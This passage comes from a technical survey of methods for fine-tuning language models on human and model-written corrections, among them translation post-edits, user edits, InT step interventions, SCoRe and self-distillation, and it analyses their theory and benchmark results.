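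A 7-billion-parameter Tower model fine-tuned on the complete post-edits chose a term from the dictionary 94.4% of the time, but only 53.7% of its choices matched the post-editor's, and 34.4% repeated the original system's mistake. Further training with SFT and preference losses, each applied both to the whole text and to the term alone, raised the match rate to 56.3%. SFT on the term's tokens alone reached 56.1%, though it slightly lowered overall translation quality. The preference losses therefore added little beyond the gain from giving the corrected words extra weight.

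Berger and colleagues note that post-editors differ in which term they use, so no model could match all of them. Some of the remaining errors may therefore not be real mistakes. This disagreement also weakens the case that post-edits are reliable by construction.

### Three kinds of feedback in one edit

Developers can use a translator's post-edit both as a target for training and as a preference for the edited text over the original. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) add a third use, as a penalty on the original text, and work out when each is best for training. They consider a writing assistant that drafts an email or a summary, which the user edits before using it.

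Let $y$ be the model's draft for a request $x$, and $y'$ the edited text, which may be the same as $y$. SFT can train on $y'$, and DPO can train on the pair, with $y'$ as the chosen answer and $y$ as the rejected one. The edit distance between $y$ and $y'$ measures how much work the draft caused, so reinforcement learning can use it to train the model to write drafts that need less editing.

Misra and colleagues describe the user as a probability distribution, $q(y'\mid x,y)$, over what a draft turns into. The cost of a draft, $c(x,y)$, is the average edit distance between the draft and what this user makes of it. The best policy has the same form as DPO's exact solution, with the negative of the cost as the reward:

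$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

The analysis rests mainly on an assumption about users that Misra and colleagues call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

The left side of the equation is the ratio of how often the user turns $y$ into $y'$ to how often they turn $y'$ into $y$. This must equal the ratio of the probability of $y'$ to that of $y$ under the best policy. Users may therefore sometimes change good text into worse text, as long as they make the reverse edit more often.

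### From the balance equation to DPO

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which research on DPO usually applies to two answers sampled independently. In an edited pair, one answer is an edit of the other, but the Bradley–Terry model still fits because of the balance equation.

A pair containing $y$ and $y'$ can arise in two ways. Either the model writes $y$ and the user changes it to $y'$, or the model writes $y'$ and the user changes it to $y$. Leaving out $x$ for brevity, the share of such pairs in which $y'$ is the preferred answer is

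$$P(y'\succ y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y'\mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y'\mid y)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,q(y\mid y')}$$

The balance equation lets us replace $q(y'\mid y)$ with $\pi^*(y')$ and $q(y\mid y')$ with $\pi^*(y)$, because only their ratio matters. Writing out $\pi^*$ then puts the same factor, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')/Z$, in every term, and it cancels. What remains is

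$$P(y'\succ y)=\frac{e^{-c(y')/\beta}}{e^{-c(y')/\beta}+e^{-c(y)/\beta}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y)-c(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $-c/\beta$ as the reward. (The main text of the paper omits the division by $\beta$, but the full proof includes it.)

Suppose the assistant can write only two versions of the restaurant sentence. It writes the wrong one, with "2", two thirds of the time and the right one, with "3", one third of the time. The user is in a hurry and corrects only 45% of the wrong sentences. The user also sometimes misreads the table and changes 5% of the right sentences to the wrong count. The ratio is 45 to 5, so the balance equation requires the best policy to write "3" nine times as often as "2", or 90% of the time. If each change carries a penalty of 1, the equation holds only for $\beta\approx0.14$.

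In 30% of all sentences the user corrects an error, and in 1.7% the user introduces one. The right version is therefore preferred in 94.7% of the edited pairs, 18 times as often as the wrong one. DPO with a coefficient of 1 multiplies the original odds of 1 to 2 by 18, which gives 9 to 1, the odds under the best policy. The proof covers only that coefficient. In their experiments, Misra and colleagues used the more usual 0.1 or 0.5, and a coefficient of 0.1 would multiply the odds by 18 to the tenth power. The model would then practically never write "2", which is fine for a miscount but too strong for a mild preference, such as one for shorter emails.

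### Users who don't fit the equation

If a user reliably fixes errors and never introduces one into a correct sentence, the denominator on the left of the balance equation is zero and the ratio is infinite. The ratio on the right is finite, because softmax gives every answer some probability and the costs are bounded, so such a user breaks the assumption. In this user's data, the correct version wins every pair, so no finite difference in reward fits, and DPO can always lower its loss by widening the margin.

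DPO may still work well for such a user, as it often does in experiments where the same kind of answer always wins. But the guarantee no longer applies, and a developer would most want edits from these users.

Misra and colleagues give only one example of a user who satisfies the equation, and it is a strange one, because the user ignores the draft. In one setting of the example, with ten possible answers, the user writes the best answer 55% of the time and each of the other nine 5% of the time. This user would therefore replace a perfect draft with a worse one 45% of the time. The example also weights all changes equally, whatever their size.

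### When each method should win

SFT on edited answers teaches the model to write what the user's edits produce. In the restaurant example, the user corrects 45% of the wrong sentences and leaves 95% of the right ones right, so about 62% of the edited sentences have the correct count. With unlimited data, SFT would therefore raise the model's share of correct sentences from 33% to only 62%. DPO would raise it to 90%, because it learns from the ratio of how often each version is preferred to the other, and this ratio can be the same for a hurried user and a careful one.

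Misra and colleagues prove a general version of this result for SFT. They assume that the user turns any draft into the best answer with a probability of at least $\gamma$. If $q\circ\pi$ is the distribution of answers after the user has edited the drafts of a policy $\pi$, then

$$\lVert q\circ\pi-\pi^*\rVert\le(1-\gamma)\,\lVert\pi-\pi^*\rVert$$

The bars stand for the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. First, summing the balance equation over all drafts shows that editing leaves the best policy $\pi^*$ unchanged, so it is a fixed point. Second, a share $\gamma$ of the edits ends at the same best answer whatever the draft was, so that share adds nothing to the difference between the two policies.

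Editing is thus a contraction, which brings any policy closer to the best one. In the example, $\gamma$ is 0.45, so the distance must shrink by at least 45%, and it actually halves. If the assistant trains on the edits and the user then edits its new drafts, the share of correct counts rises from 62% to 76%, then to 83%. Misra and colleagues also show that when this procedure is repeated, the average shortfall per draft goes to zero over time.

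Their theorems for a single round of training favor each method under different conditions:

| Method | What limits it | Conditions that favor it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | An error of up to about $(1-\gamma)$ times the original distance, which more data can't remove | Users finish their edits, or the model is already close to what they want |
| DPO | How well the pairs cover the answers the trained model will write | Good coverage, even if users edit only partway |
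| Reinforcement learning | How rarely the original model writes good answers, and how complicated the cost is to learn | A simple cost function, and drafts that already include good answers |

The result for reinforcement learning doesn't need the balance equation, since it uses only the measured costs.

The theorem for DPO is weaker than it looks, because one step of its proof replaces the actual distribution of edited pairs with one in which the draft and the final answer are independent. Under the balance equation, the two distributions are equal only if the user ignores the draft, as in the paper's example. It should be possible to repair the proof by measuring coverage on the actual pairs. But users who make few or small edits would then provide poor coverage, because their pairs compare only similar answers. DPO would still have no fixed error like SFT's, but it might need much more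 data from such users.

### Strong and weak simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested the methods on summaries and emails, using tasks from earlier work. The source texts came from four kinds of document, such as books and scientific articles, and each kind had its own list of user preferences. The user might want bullet points and brevity for one kind and a question-and-answer format for another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the drafts without seeing these lists, and Qwen3-32B played the user and edited the drafts.

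A strong user edited each draft to satisfy every preference on the list, while a weak user with the same preferences edited it to satisfy only some of them, picked at random. Each type of user produced 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails.

A strong user edited 200 new drafts from each trained model. The table shows the mean edit distance, counted in words and divided by the draft's length, so lower is better. It can exceed 1 if the user deletes the draft and writes something longer. The column headings name the user whose edits the model trained on.

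| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, SFT did much better with the strong user's edits than with the weak user's, as the theory predicts. With the weak user's edits, it hardly improved on the untrained model. DPO beat SFT in three of the four combinations of task and user, including both for emails, where it did equally well with either user's edits.

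On summaries, DPO did worse with the strong user's edits than with the weak user's, and worse than no training. The theory doesn't explain this. The strong user's rewrites may have been so far from Llama's drafts that DPO could widen the margin between them just by making the drafts improbable, without making the rewrites likely. Adding an SFT term, which counteracts this, cut the cost from 1.08 to 0.21. But on emails edited by the weak user, the same combination had a cost of 0.49, worse than either loss alone.

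The method in the last row keeps all three trained models and learns during use which one to rely on. For each new request, it picks the model with the lowest average cost so far, after subtracting a bonus for models it has tried less often. This avoids the worst failures but uses some of the 200 requests on inferior models. On average, it was never more than about 0.08 behind the best method in any column, while the combined loss was 0.15 behind in one. Misra and colleagues report worst-case gaps that are closer together, at 0.159 and 0.161, probably because they take the worst column in each run before averaging.

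Misra and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.3-70B as the user, without retraining anything. Most of the pattern held, including DPO's lead over SFT on emails. DPO's lead on summaries from the weak user disappeared (0.78 against 0.77 for SFT), so that part of the evidence for DPO's robustness is weak.

The models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off answers from every method once they had repeated 200 characters in a row, so the costs in the table are for trimmed answers, and a user who received the raw text would have had more to delete. How they chose settings may have contributed to the repetition. They picked the version of each model that gave the highest probability to held-out edits, which is the quantity SFT optimizes and a poor guide to whether DPO has produced a usable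 model.

The researchers didn't run reinforcement learning because it was difficult to implement, so the theorem about costs is untested. Qwen simulated all the users, editing according to a written list of preferences. Its edits may be more consistent than those of real users because they weren't affected by fatigue or changing preferences.

### Partial edits

A weak user's partial edit can show a model how to improve even when the edited text is a poor example to imitate. Suppose a draft email is too long and too casual and has no greeting, and the user adds only a greeting before sending it. SFT trains the model to write the whole edited email, including the two faults the user left in. In a preference pair, both emails have those faults, so most of their effect on training cancels and the model mainly learns to add the greeting. If the user shortens the next email and makes another one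 more formal, a model trained with DPO can learn all three preferences, even though each edited email is still flawed.

But an edit doesn't show how far the model should take a change. If a user cuts a 200-word email to 150 words, SFT moves the model towards 150. DPO teaches the model that shorter is better, and with a small $\beta$ its emails may shrink to 100 words or even 20. This may be one reason combining the two losses worked so well on summaries, since the SFT term keeps the model near text that a user has accepted.

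Partial edits also make edit distance a misleading measure of how bad a draft was. A user who fixes one fault out of three has a smaller edit distance than one who fixes all three, so the first user's drafts seem better. The measure also gives little weight to a wrong number. Changing "2" to "3" in the restaurant sentence gives an edit distance of about 0.1, while rephrasing a correct sentence for style can easily give one five times as large.

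The difference between a direction and a target grows when developers replace the model. A company may have years of post-edits of an old translation system's output and a new model whose translations are already better than those post-edits. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Amazon with English–Hindi post-edits and GPT-OSS 120B, an open language model. The translators had mostly kept the old system's phrasing. Their post-edits were closer to the old system's draft in 55% of cases and to the new model's translation in 24%. But the translators had also corrected some mistakes that the new model also made, especially overly formal vocabulary, and Dhaipule and colleagues selected 24,000 pairs with such corrections.

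The table shows how training changed the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks run by a language model. Amazon doesn't publish the shares themselves.

| Training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SFT on the post-edits | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| APO-down | +0.6 |
| APO-down with an anchor | +7.4 |
| APO-down with an anchor and a token-level penalty (StalePO) | +14.9 |

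APO-down suits cases where the chosen answer is worse than what the model writes, but by itself it gave the model no better answer to learn from. The anchor penalizes the new model when its own original translation loses probability. The token-level penalty discourages large changes in the model's predictions at each position. With all three, the model could learn the difference between the draft and the post-edit without imitating either.

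Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi translations and found a similar gain of 13.8 points. Style and fluency improved, but the share of translations that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to the language model and 3.5 according to the translators. The trained model had learned to simplify and sometimes did so where it shouldn't. On unselected English–Turkish post-edits, the overall gain was 4.6 points.

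*Tower+* (2025) reports similarly disappointing results with plain DPO. On preference data that included post-edits of translations by an earlier Tower model, DPO brought little or no improvement in translation over SFT, though a variant that weights the pairs did better. These results are compatible with the 2024 experiments with Tower-Base, where the post-edits scored well above the untrained model's own translations and so were worth imitating as well as contrasting with the translations they corrected.

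### Edits that contain facts the model never saw

A user's edit can also be complete and correct but still impossible to learn from. Doctors increasingly use AI systems to draft their notes, then correct the drafts before signing them. A doctor may add a test result that arrived later or something the patient said in the corridor. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analyzed 30,000 notes from a commercial product and estimated that more than 45% of the edited ones contain at least one addition that the model's input doesn't support. A model trained on these notes may learn to make up test results.

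Jeong and colleagues couldn't release real notes, so they built a test from public hospital records. Three small models wrote summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited these to match the content and style of the summaries the patients' doctors had written. SFT on the edited versions made the models' summaries more like the doctors' but less faithful to the records. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

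They then had GPT-5.5 split each revision into single edits and undo those without support in the records. SFT on the filtered versions kept most of the improvement and largely avoided the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays, and for eight of them found the original model's summary more faithful than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits was at least as faithful as the original for nine of the ten. For one of the models, the filter agreed with clinicians about whether an edit had support in only about 78% of cases.

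Jeong and colleagues tested only SFT, but unsupported additions could do more harm in preference pairs. If a doctor's only change is to insert a potassium level, the text before it is the same in both notes and cancels out, so training pushes the model hardest toward a number it could not have inferred from its input. Removing the number would make the notes identical, and the pair would then provide no training signal.

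## Replacing the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning (InT)

In mathematics, every correct step follows from the problem, so the model could at least have found the correction itself, whereas no model can work out a potassium level that isn't in its input. These corrections are hard to learn from because models now reason for thousands of tokens before they answer, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. In *InT* (short for intervention training), Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) have a model find the first wrong step in its own failed solution and write a single replacement step, called an intervention. They fine-tune the model on the corrected text, then continue with reinforcement learning.

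### How a wrong answer counts against right steps

Reinforcement learning on math problems usually bases the reward only on the final answer. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward of 1 or 0 for each attempt. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training scales the update from every token in the attempt by this same advantage.

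Suppose the model succeeds in one of eight attempts. The average reward is 1/8, so every token of the successful attempt gets a weight of +7/8, and every token of the other seven gets −1/8. If a failed attempt has 99 correct steps and one sign error, training lowers the probability of all 100. A useless detour in the successful attempt gets the same +7/8 weight as the idea that solved the problem.

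With enough attempts, these mistakes average out. If half of all attempts begin with the right substitution, 10% of those succeed, and no others do, the overall success rate is 5%. An attempt with the substitution then has an average advantage of 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05, so training slowly makes the substitution more common. But in 66% of groups of eight, no attempt succeeds, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. On the hard problems that Yang and colleagues collected, more than 80% of groups had no successful attempt at the start of training. Many of the discarded steps were correct, since over 60% of first errors came after the 50th step.

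### Finding the error and writing the step

In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues use Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters. Its prompt contains the problem, a reference solution and the failed attempt, cut into numbered steps. The model is asked to check every step and find the first critical error, meaning a factual or logical error that the attempt never corrects. It then writes a step to insert before the error, written as the student and without giving the final answer. The same model can do both jobs because comparing an attempt with a solution is easier than finding a solution. Yang and colleagues correct only the first error because later ones often follow from it.

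In one example from Yang and colleagues, the problem is to find the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. Step 14 of the attempt is the false claim that a finite number of blocks would force the sequence to repeat, and the attempt ends with the answer "infinity". The replacement step introduces the Fibonacci word, a sequence of 0s and 1s, and includes the fact that it has exactly $k+1$ different blocks of length $k$. Setting $k=2025$ gives the correct answer, 2,026. Yang and colleagues discard replacement steps that contain the final answer, but a step like this one can pass the check and reveal almost as much.

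### What the replacement adds

One way to measure the value of a step is to stop the solution there and have the model finish it many times. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) defines the continuation value as the probability that such a continuation ends in the right answer. Yang and colleagues estimated it for 334 competition problems that Qwen had failed to solve in 128 attempts each.

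| What the model continues from | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.098% |
| The steps before the error | 31 | 0.073% |
| Those steps and the wrong step | 29 | 0.071% |
| Those steps and a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.171% |
| Those steps and a replacement written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |
| The same, but a 30-billion-parameter model writes the replacement | 101 | 2.87% |

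Continuing from the replacement step succeeded 22 times as often as continuing from the error, and 16 times as often as starting again. Yang and colleagues report 32 continuations per problem, but with that many, solving 29 problems would require a success rate of at least 0.27%. The lower rates they report would fit about 128 continuations per problem.

The error barely lowered the success rate, from 0.073% just before it to 0.071% just after, so the attempt was already very unlikely to succeed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes* draws a related distinction between the first step that is wrong on its own terms and the step after which success becomes unlikely. These can be different steps in long solutions that revise earlier work. On these problems, the replacement both corrected the mistake and introduced an idea the model would hardly ever have had. The idea came mostly from the reference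 solution, since replacements written without it raised the success rate to only 0.171%.

Knowing where the error is can help on easier problems. In an earlier version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replacement steps for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Of 235 problems, the small model solved 98 from scratch, 120 when it continued from the steps before the error, and 145 when it was also given the replacement step. Locating the error and replacing the step therefore helped about equally.

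For coding agents, the newly written turn mattered much more than the choice of where to restart. In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent review its failed run with the test results, choose a point to restart from and write the first turn of the new continuation. With GPT-5.6 Luna on the DeepSWE benchmark, this solved 85.8% of tasks. Restarting from the chosen point without a written turn solved 49.6%, and a single attempt solved 42.5%. The version without the written turn also restarted fewer times (183 against 325), which may explain part of its lower score.

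A reference solution can also go directly into the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared their replacement steps with hints taken from the first third of the reference solution. On 176 problems, the model solved 11 with hints, 18 with replacement steps and 25 with both. However, they had chosen problems that the model had already failed 16 times with hints, which put hints at a disadvantage in the comparison.

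### Which part of the corrected solution to train on

A corrected solution has three parts: the steps before the error (the prefix), the replacement step, and the continuation the model writes afterwards (the suffix). Yang and colleagues tested which parts to use as targets for SFT. They also tested a filter that keeps a replacement only if at least one of 32 continuations from it reaches the right answer.

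| Training text | Problems solved, of 235 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and replacement, filtered | 202 | 7.71% |
| The same, unfiltered | 196 | 5.06% |
| Replacement without the prefix | 162 | 2.87% |
| Prefix, replacement and suffix | 111 | 2.31% |

InT explains that it includes the prefix because a replacement step is useful only if the model reaches the place where it belongs. If training changes how the model begins its solutions, the model will make different errors and the learned correction won't apply. Training on the prefix keeps those beginnings stable. It may also help with credit assignment. The prefix contains only steps that passed the check, so SFT raises the probability of correct steps in failed attempts, while outcome rewards lower it. IterPref had a similar result with programs, where rewarding only the repaired lines destroyed the model's basic ability to write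 code.

Leaving out the suffix matters even more. Yang and colleagues suspect that copying one successful ending narrows the range of endings the model will explore later. The suffix may also dilute the replacement step. Replacement steps are mostly under 200 tokens, while full attempts average nearly 7,000. If a 150-token replacement follows a 2,000-token prefix, it makes up 7% of the training text, but adding a 5,000-token suffix reduces that to 2%.

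The final training set has 1,076 problems, and four passes over it in batches of 64 make fewer than 70 small updates. Training uses no rejected answers, so the wrong step loses probability only because the replacement gains some, just as "2" becomes less likely when SFT trains a model to write "3".

### One new step against a whole rewrite

In CLAIR, a stronger model did the revising, so its skill could account for part of the gain. InT has a better control, in which Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same failed attempts and reference solutions but asked it to rewrite each solution in full. They also fine-tuned copies of the model on the reference solutions and on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model.

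The InT texts were the most probable under the original model, followed by that model's own full rewrites, DeepSeek-R1's text and the reference solutions. Success after fine-tuning largely followed the same order. The InT model did best on both training and test problems, whether it had one attempt or many. Fine-tuning on the less probable texts also made the model's next-token predictions more random, which Yang and colleagues consider a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. They note that the link between probability and success may not be causal.

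The comparison with full rewrites holds the writer's skill and the outside information constant, so neither can explain InT's advantage. But besides being more heavily edited, the rewrites continue to the final answer, while the InT texts stop after the replacement step. Adding the suffix to InT's own texts cut the number of solved problems almost in half. A fairer test would cut the rewrites short or include the suffix in the InT texts. The InT texts also have a high average probability partly because most of their tokens come from an attempt the model had already written. The replacement step could be quite improbable without lowering the average much.

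Full rewrites may also make poor training data because of their confident tone. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compared two sets of 800 correct solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model. Without help, the model wrote about 12,000 tokens per solution and often expressed doubt. When its prompt contained the solution, it wrote about 2,000 tokens and sounded confident. Fine-tuning on the confident solutions trains the model to write as if the solution were in its prompt, and suppresses the expressions of doubt that would lead it to check its work. Replacing a single step keeps nearly all of the original expressions of doubt.

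Probability doesn't always predict which text trains better. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, used a method called SPLICE to repair a 30-billion-parameter model's solutions as it wrote them. When a solution stalled, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a reference solution, cut it back to the last useful paragraph and added a hint in the model's own style. The repaired solutions were less probable than untouched ones, with a typical probability per token of about 0.68 instead of 0.78. Yet a 4-billion-parameter student trained on them scored 64.4% on the AIME, a high-school math competition, compared with 60.6% after training on untouched solutions. Its average score on olympiad proofs was also higher, at 1.15 out of 7 instead of 0.97.

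These probabilities come from the large model's base version, not the student, so they don't measure how unfamiliar the text was to the model that trained on it. SPLICE also trained on complete solutions, including everything after the hint, which InT found harmful. Unlike InT's model, the SPLICE student was learning to reason at length from another model, so it had more to gain from seeing whole solutions.

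These experiments all use SFT, so they don't test the value of contrast. The wrong step and its replacement would make an edited pair, with the problem and the correct prefix as the prompt. RISE trained on pairs of this form, but with inserted errors. Running DPO on InT's pairs would show what the model gains from training with its own wrong step as the rejected answer.

### Results after reinforcement learning

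All versions of the model were then trained with GRPO for 400 steps on the hard problems. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks and, for AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist, the percentage of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. IMO-AnswerBench contains problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average |
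|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| GRPO only | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
| GRPO with hints | 16.9 | 47.3 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 29.9 |
| SFT on reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| SFT on full rewrites, then GRPO | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 28.7 |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 34.9 |

InT followed by GRPO gained about 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but GRPO alone gained almost 12. The 2.2-point difference is less than one problem, since the test used only 40 problems and each was worth 2.5 points. Yang and colleagues drew their training problems from a pool that included the other 360 IMO-AnswerBench problems, which may be why GRPO alone did so well on this test. InT's lead over GRPO was largest on Apex Shortlist, at 5.5 points.

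The published averages, 33.7 for InT and 28.3 for GRPO, include the score on the training problems. Without that score, InT's lead shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.0. More strikingly, SFT on reference solutions eliminated the whole benefit of GRPO, and SFT on full rewrites lowered the average by about 3 points, although it raised the score on the training problems from 13.5 to 23.2.

### Correcting mistakes the model no longer makes (SCoRe)

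InT removes the error from the training text. A developer could instead leave the error in and teach the model to notice and fix it. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started by trying this with recorded corrections. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered math problems, then was told to look for an error and try again. Before any training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

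Kumar and colleagues paired wrong answers with correct ones and fine-tuned the model to produce the second from the first. After this training, the model's accuracy rose slightly between its first and second attempts, from 52.4% to 54.2%. But it was barely better at correcting errors, turning a wrong answer into a right one on 5.4% of problems, compared with 4.6% before. Most of the improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers, which happened on 3.6% of problems instead of 15.8%. When they added examples in which both attempts were correct, no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

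They found two causes. The first was that the fine-tuned models often repeated their first answer or made only small changes, as measured by the edit distance between attempts. The second was distribution shift. During training, the model got steadily better at correcting first attempts recorded from the original model, even on problems outside the training set, but much worse at correcting its own new first attempts. Training had changed the mistakes it made, so the recorded corrections no longer matched them.

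The proposed remedy, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on attempts written by the current model. In the first stage, the model learns to improve its second attempt while keeping its first attempts close to the original model's. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. On math, the change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second improved by 15.6 points, from −11.2 for the original model to about +4.4. Supervised fine-tuning on recorded pairs brought it to +1.8, so SCoRe's advantage over fine-tuning on this measure is much smaller than its advantage over the original model.

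The same shift can occur in InT because it collects its prefixes once, before training. Including the prefix in the SFT target limits how far the model's openings can drift, and the GRPO stage then trains on fresh attempts. InT also requires less of the model, which has to write a better step but not recognize a bad one.

### Comparing continuations of the same prefix (R3L and CBPO)

Some methods from 2026 keep the failed continuation and train on the contrast between it and a better one. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model review each attempt, identify the turn where it went wrong and restart from there with written advice. The training text omits the advice, so the model has to learn to do without it. Each group of eight attempts contains four ordinary attempts and four retries.

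The failed and successful versions share everything before the restart. This shared text cancels out in DPO but not in GRPO, where the two attempts have advantages of different sizes, so Shi and colleagues exclude it from the GRPO loss. They also triple the weight of successful attempts to keep the many failures from dominating. The table shows what each part contributed for Qwen2.5-1.5B. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop simulates online shopping.

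| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3L | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.721 |
| Without excluding the prefix | 0.914 | 0.649 | 0.706 |
| Without the extra weight on successes | 0.881 | 0.646 | 0.685 |
| Without reviews and retries | 0.894 | 0.628 | 0.562 |
| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.474 |

Excluding the prefix had the smallest effect, between 0.014 and 0.015 on these tasks. Reviews and retries mattered most for math. On ALFWorld, R3L without them still beat GRPO by 0.174, so most of R3L's gain there came from its other training changes.

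R3L does slightly better when it leaves the prefix out, while InT does much worse. These results are compatible because the two methods train differently. R3L keeps sampling new attempts from the current model, so its corrections follow the openings the model currently writes. In InT's SFT stage, only the recorded prefix connects a correction to the place where it belongs.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization*, use no written advice. Their method, CBPO, finds places in an attempt where the model's next-token predictions are uncertain and samples new continuations at each place, all starting from exactly the same text. The standard deviation of the rewards at each place is its Contrastive Branch Value. If two of four continuations succeed, the value is 0.5, and if all four fail, it is 0. Training then takes larger steps on continuations from places with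 high values and smaller steps on the rest. CBPO had the highest average accuracy among the methods they compared on five math and five search benchmarks.

A high value doesn't prove that the choice at that place was important. If a model solves a problem half the time, the value will be near 0.5 even where the model is only choosing between "so" and "thus", because the outcome depends on later steps. CBPO is also limited to continuations the model can sample. On InT's hardest problems, continuing from just before the error succeeded less than once in 1,000 tries, so nearly every group there would have a value of zero.

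In *MInTRL*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) use a second model to correct the first during reinforcement learning itself. Every 512 tokens, up to four times per math problem, the second model reviews the attempt, cuts it off before the first wrong step and writes at most 64 tokens. The first model continues from there. In their theory, if the right token always has a probability of at least $\nu$, then $N$ corrected tokens can lead to solutions up to $(1/\nu)^N$ times less probable than those the model would find alone. With $\nu=0.001$, that is up to 1,000 times for one corrected token and a billion times for three. More corrections therefore reach more solutions, but the solutions eventually become too improbable to learn from. In their experiments, performance peaked at a moderate amount of correction, which fits this theory.

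### Self-distillation from feedback

A model can also learn from a correction that nobody writes down. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues describe Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model writes an answer and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message from running its program. The same model then reads its answer again with the feedback in the prompt, and training moves its ordinary predictions towards the ones it makes with feedback:

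$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}=\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,f,\,y_{<t})\big)$$

The second distribution acts as the teacher, and the gradient doesn't flow through it.

In one of their examples, the task is to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes "range(1, n + 1)", and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose that after "n" the model gives "+" a probability of 0.9 and the closing bracket 0.1, and that the feedback changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. The loss then pushes the logit for the bracket up by 0.32 and the logit for "+" down by the same amount. Where the feedback doesn't change the predictions, the loss doesn't push the logits. GRPO would have lowered the probability of every token in the failed program.

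This resembles a minimal edit, but it avoids two problems of edited pairs. The current model writes all the text, so none of it is off-policy. At every position, both distributions are also conditioned on the same earlier tokens. In the doubling example, DPO lowered the probability of "14" because it followed "7" in one answer and "8" in the other. SDPO has no second answer, so it can't create that mismatch.

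SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. Hübotter and colleagues also had the model write whole new answers with the feedback in its prompt, and SFT on the successful ones raised accuracy to 42.7%. As in InT, complete answers written with extra information improved the model less than local corrections to its own text. The SFT answers came from the initial teacher, whereas SDPO's teacher improves during training. However, SDPO with a frozen teacher also reached 48.8% in a separate test.

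Assigning credit to individual tokens explains only part of SDPO's gain over GRPO. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's token weights into a single number per answer, accuracy fell but stayed well above GRPO's. The feedback therefore helps even when training ignores where the error was. They also found that the feedback in the teacher's prompt should not include the original answer. When it did, the teacher's new attempts produced the same program output as the original 30% of the time, instead of 10%, and the trained model's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%.

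SDPO depends on a model that can interpret feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was small for the smaller Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. SDPO also produced answers to science questions that were less than a third as long as GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues see this as more efficient reasoning, and accuracy did rise on most of those tasks. But *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* suggests that on harder math problems, answers may be shorter because the model checks its work less.

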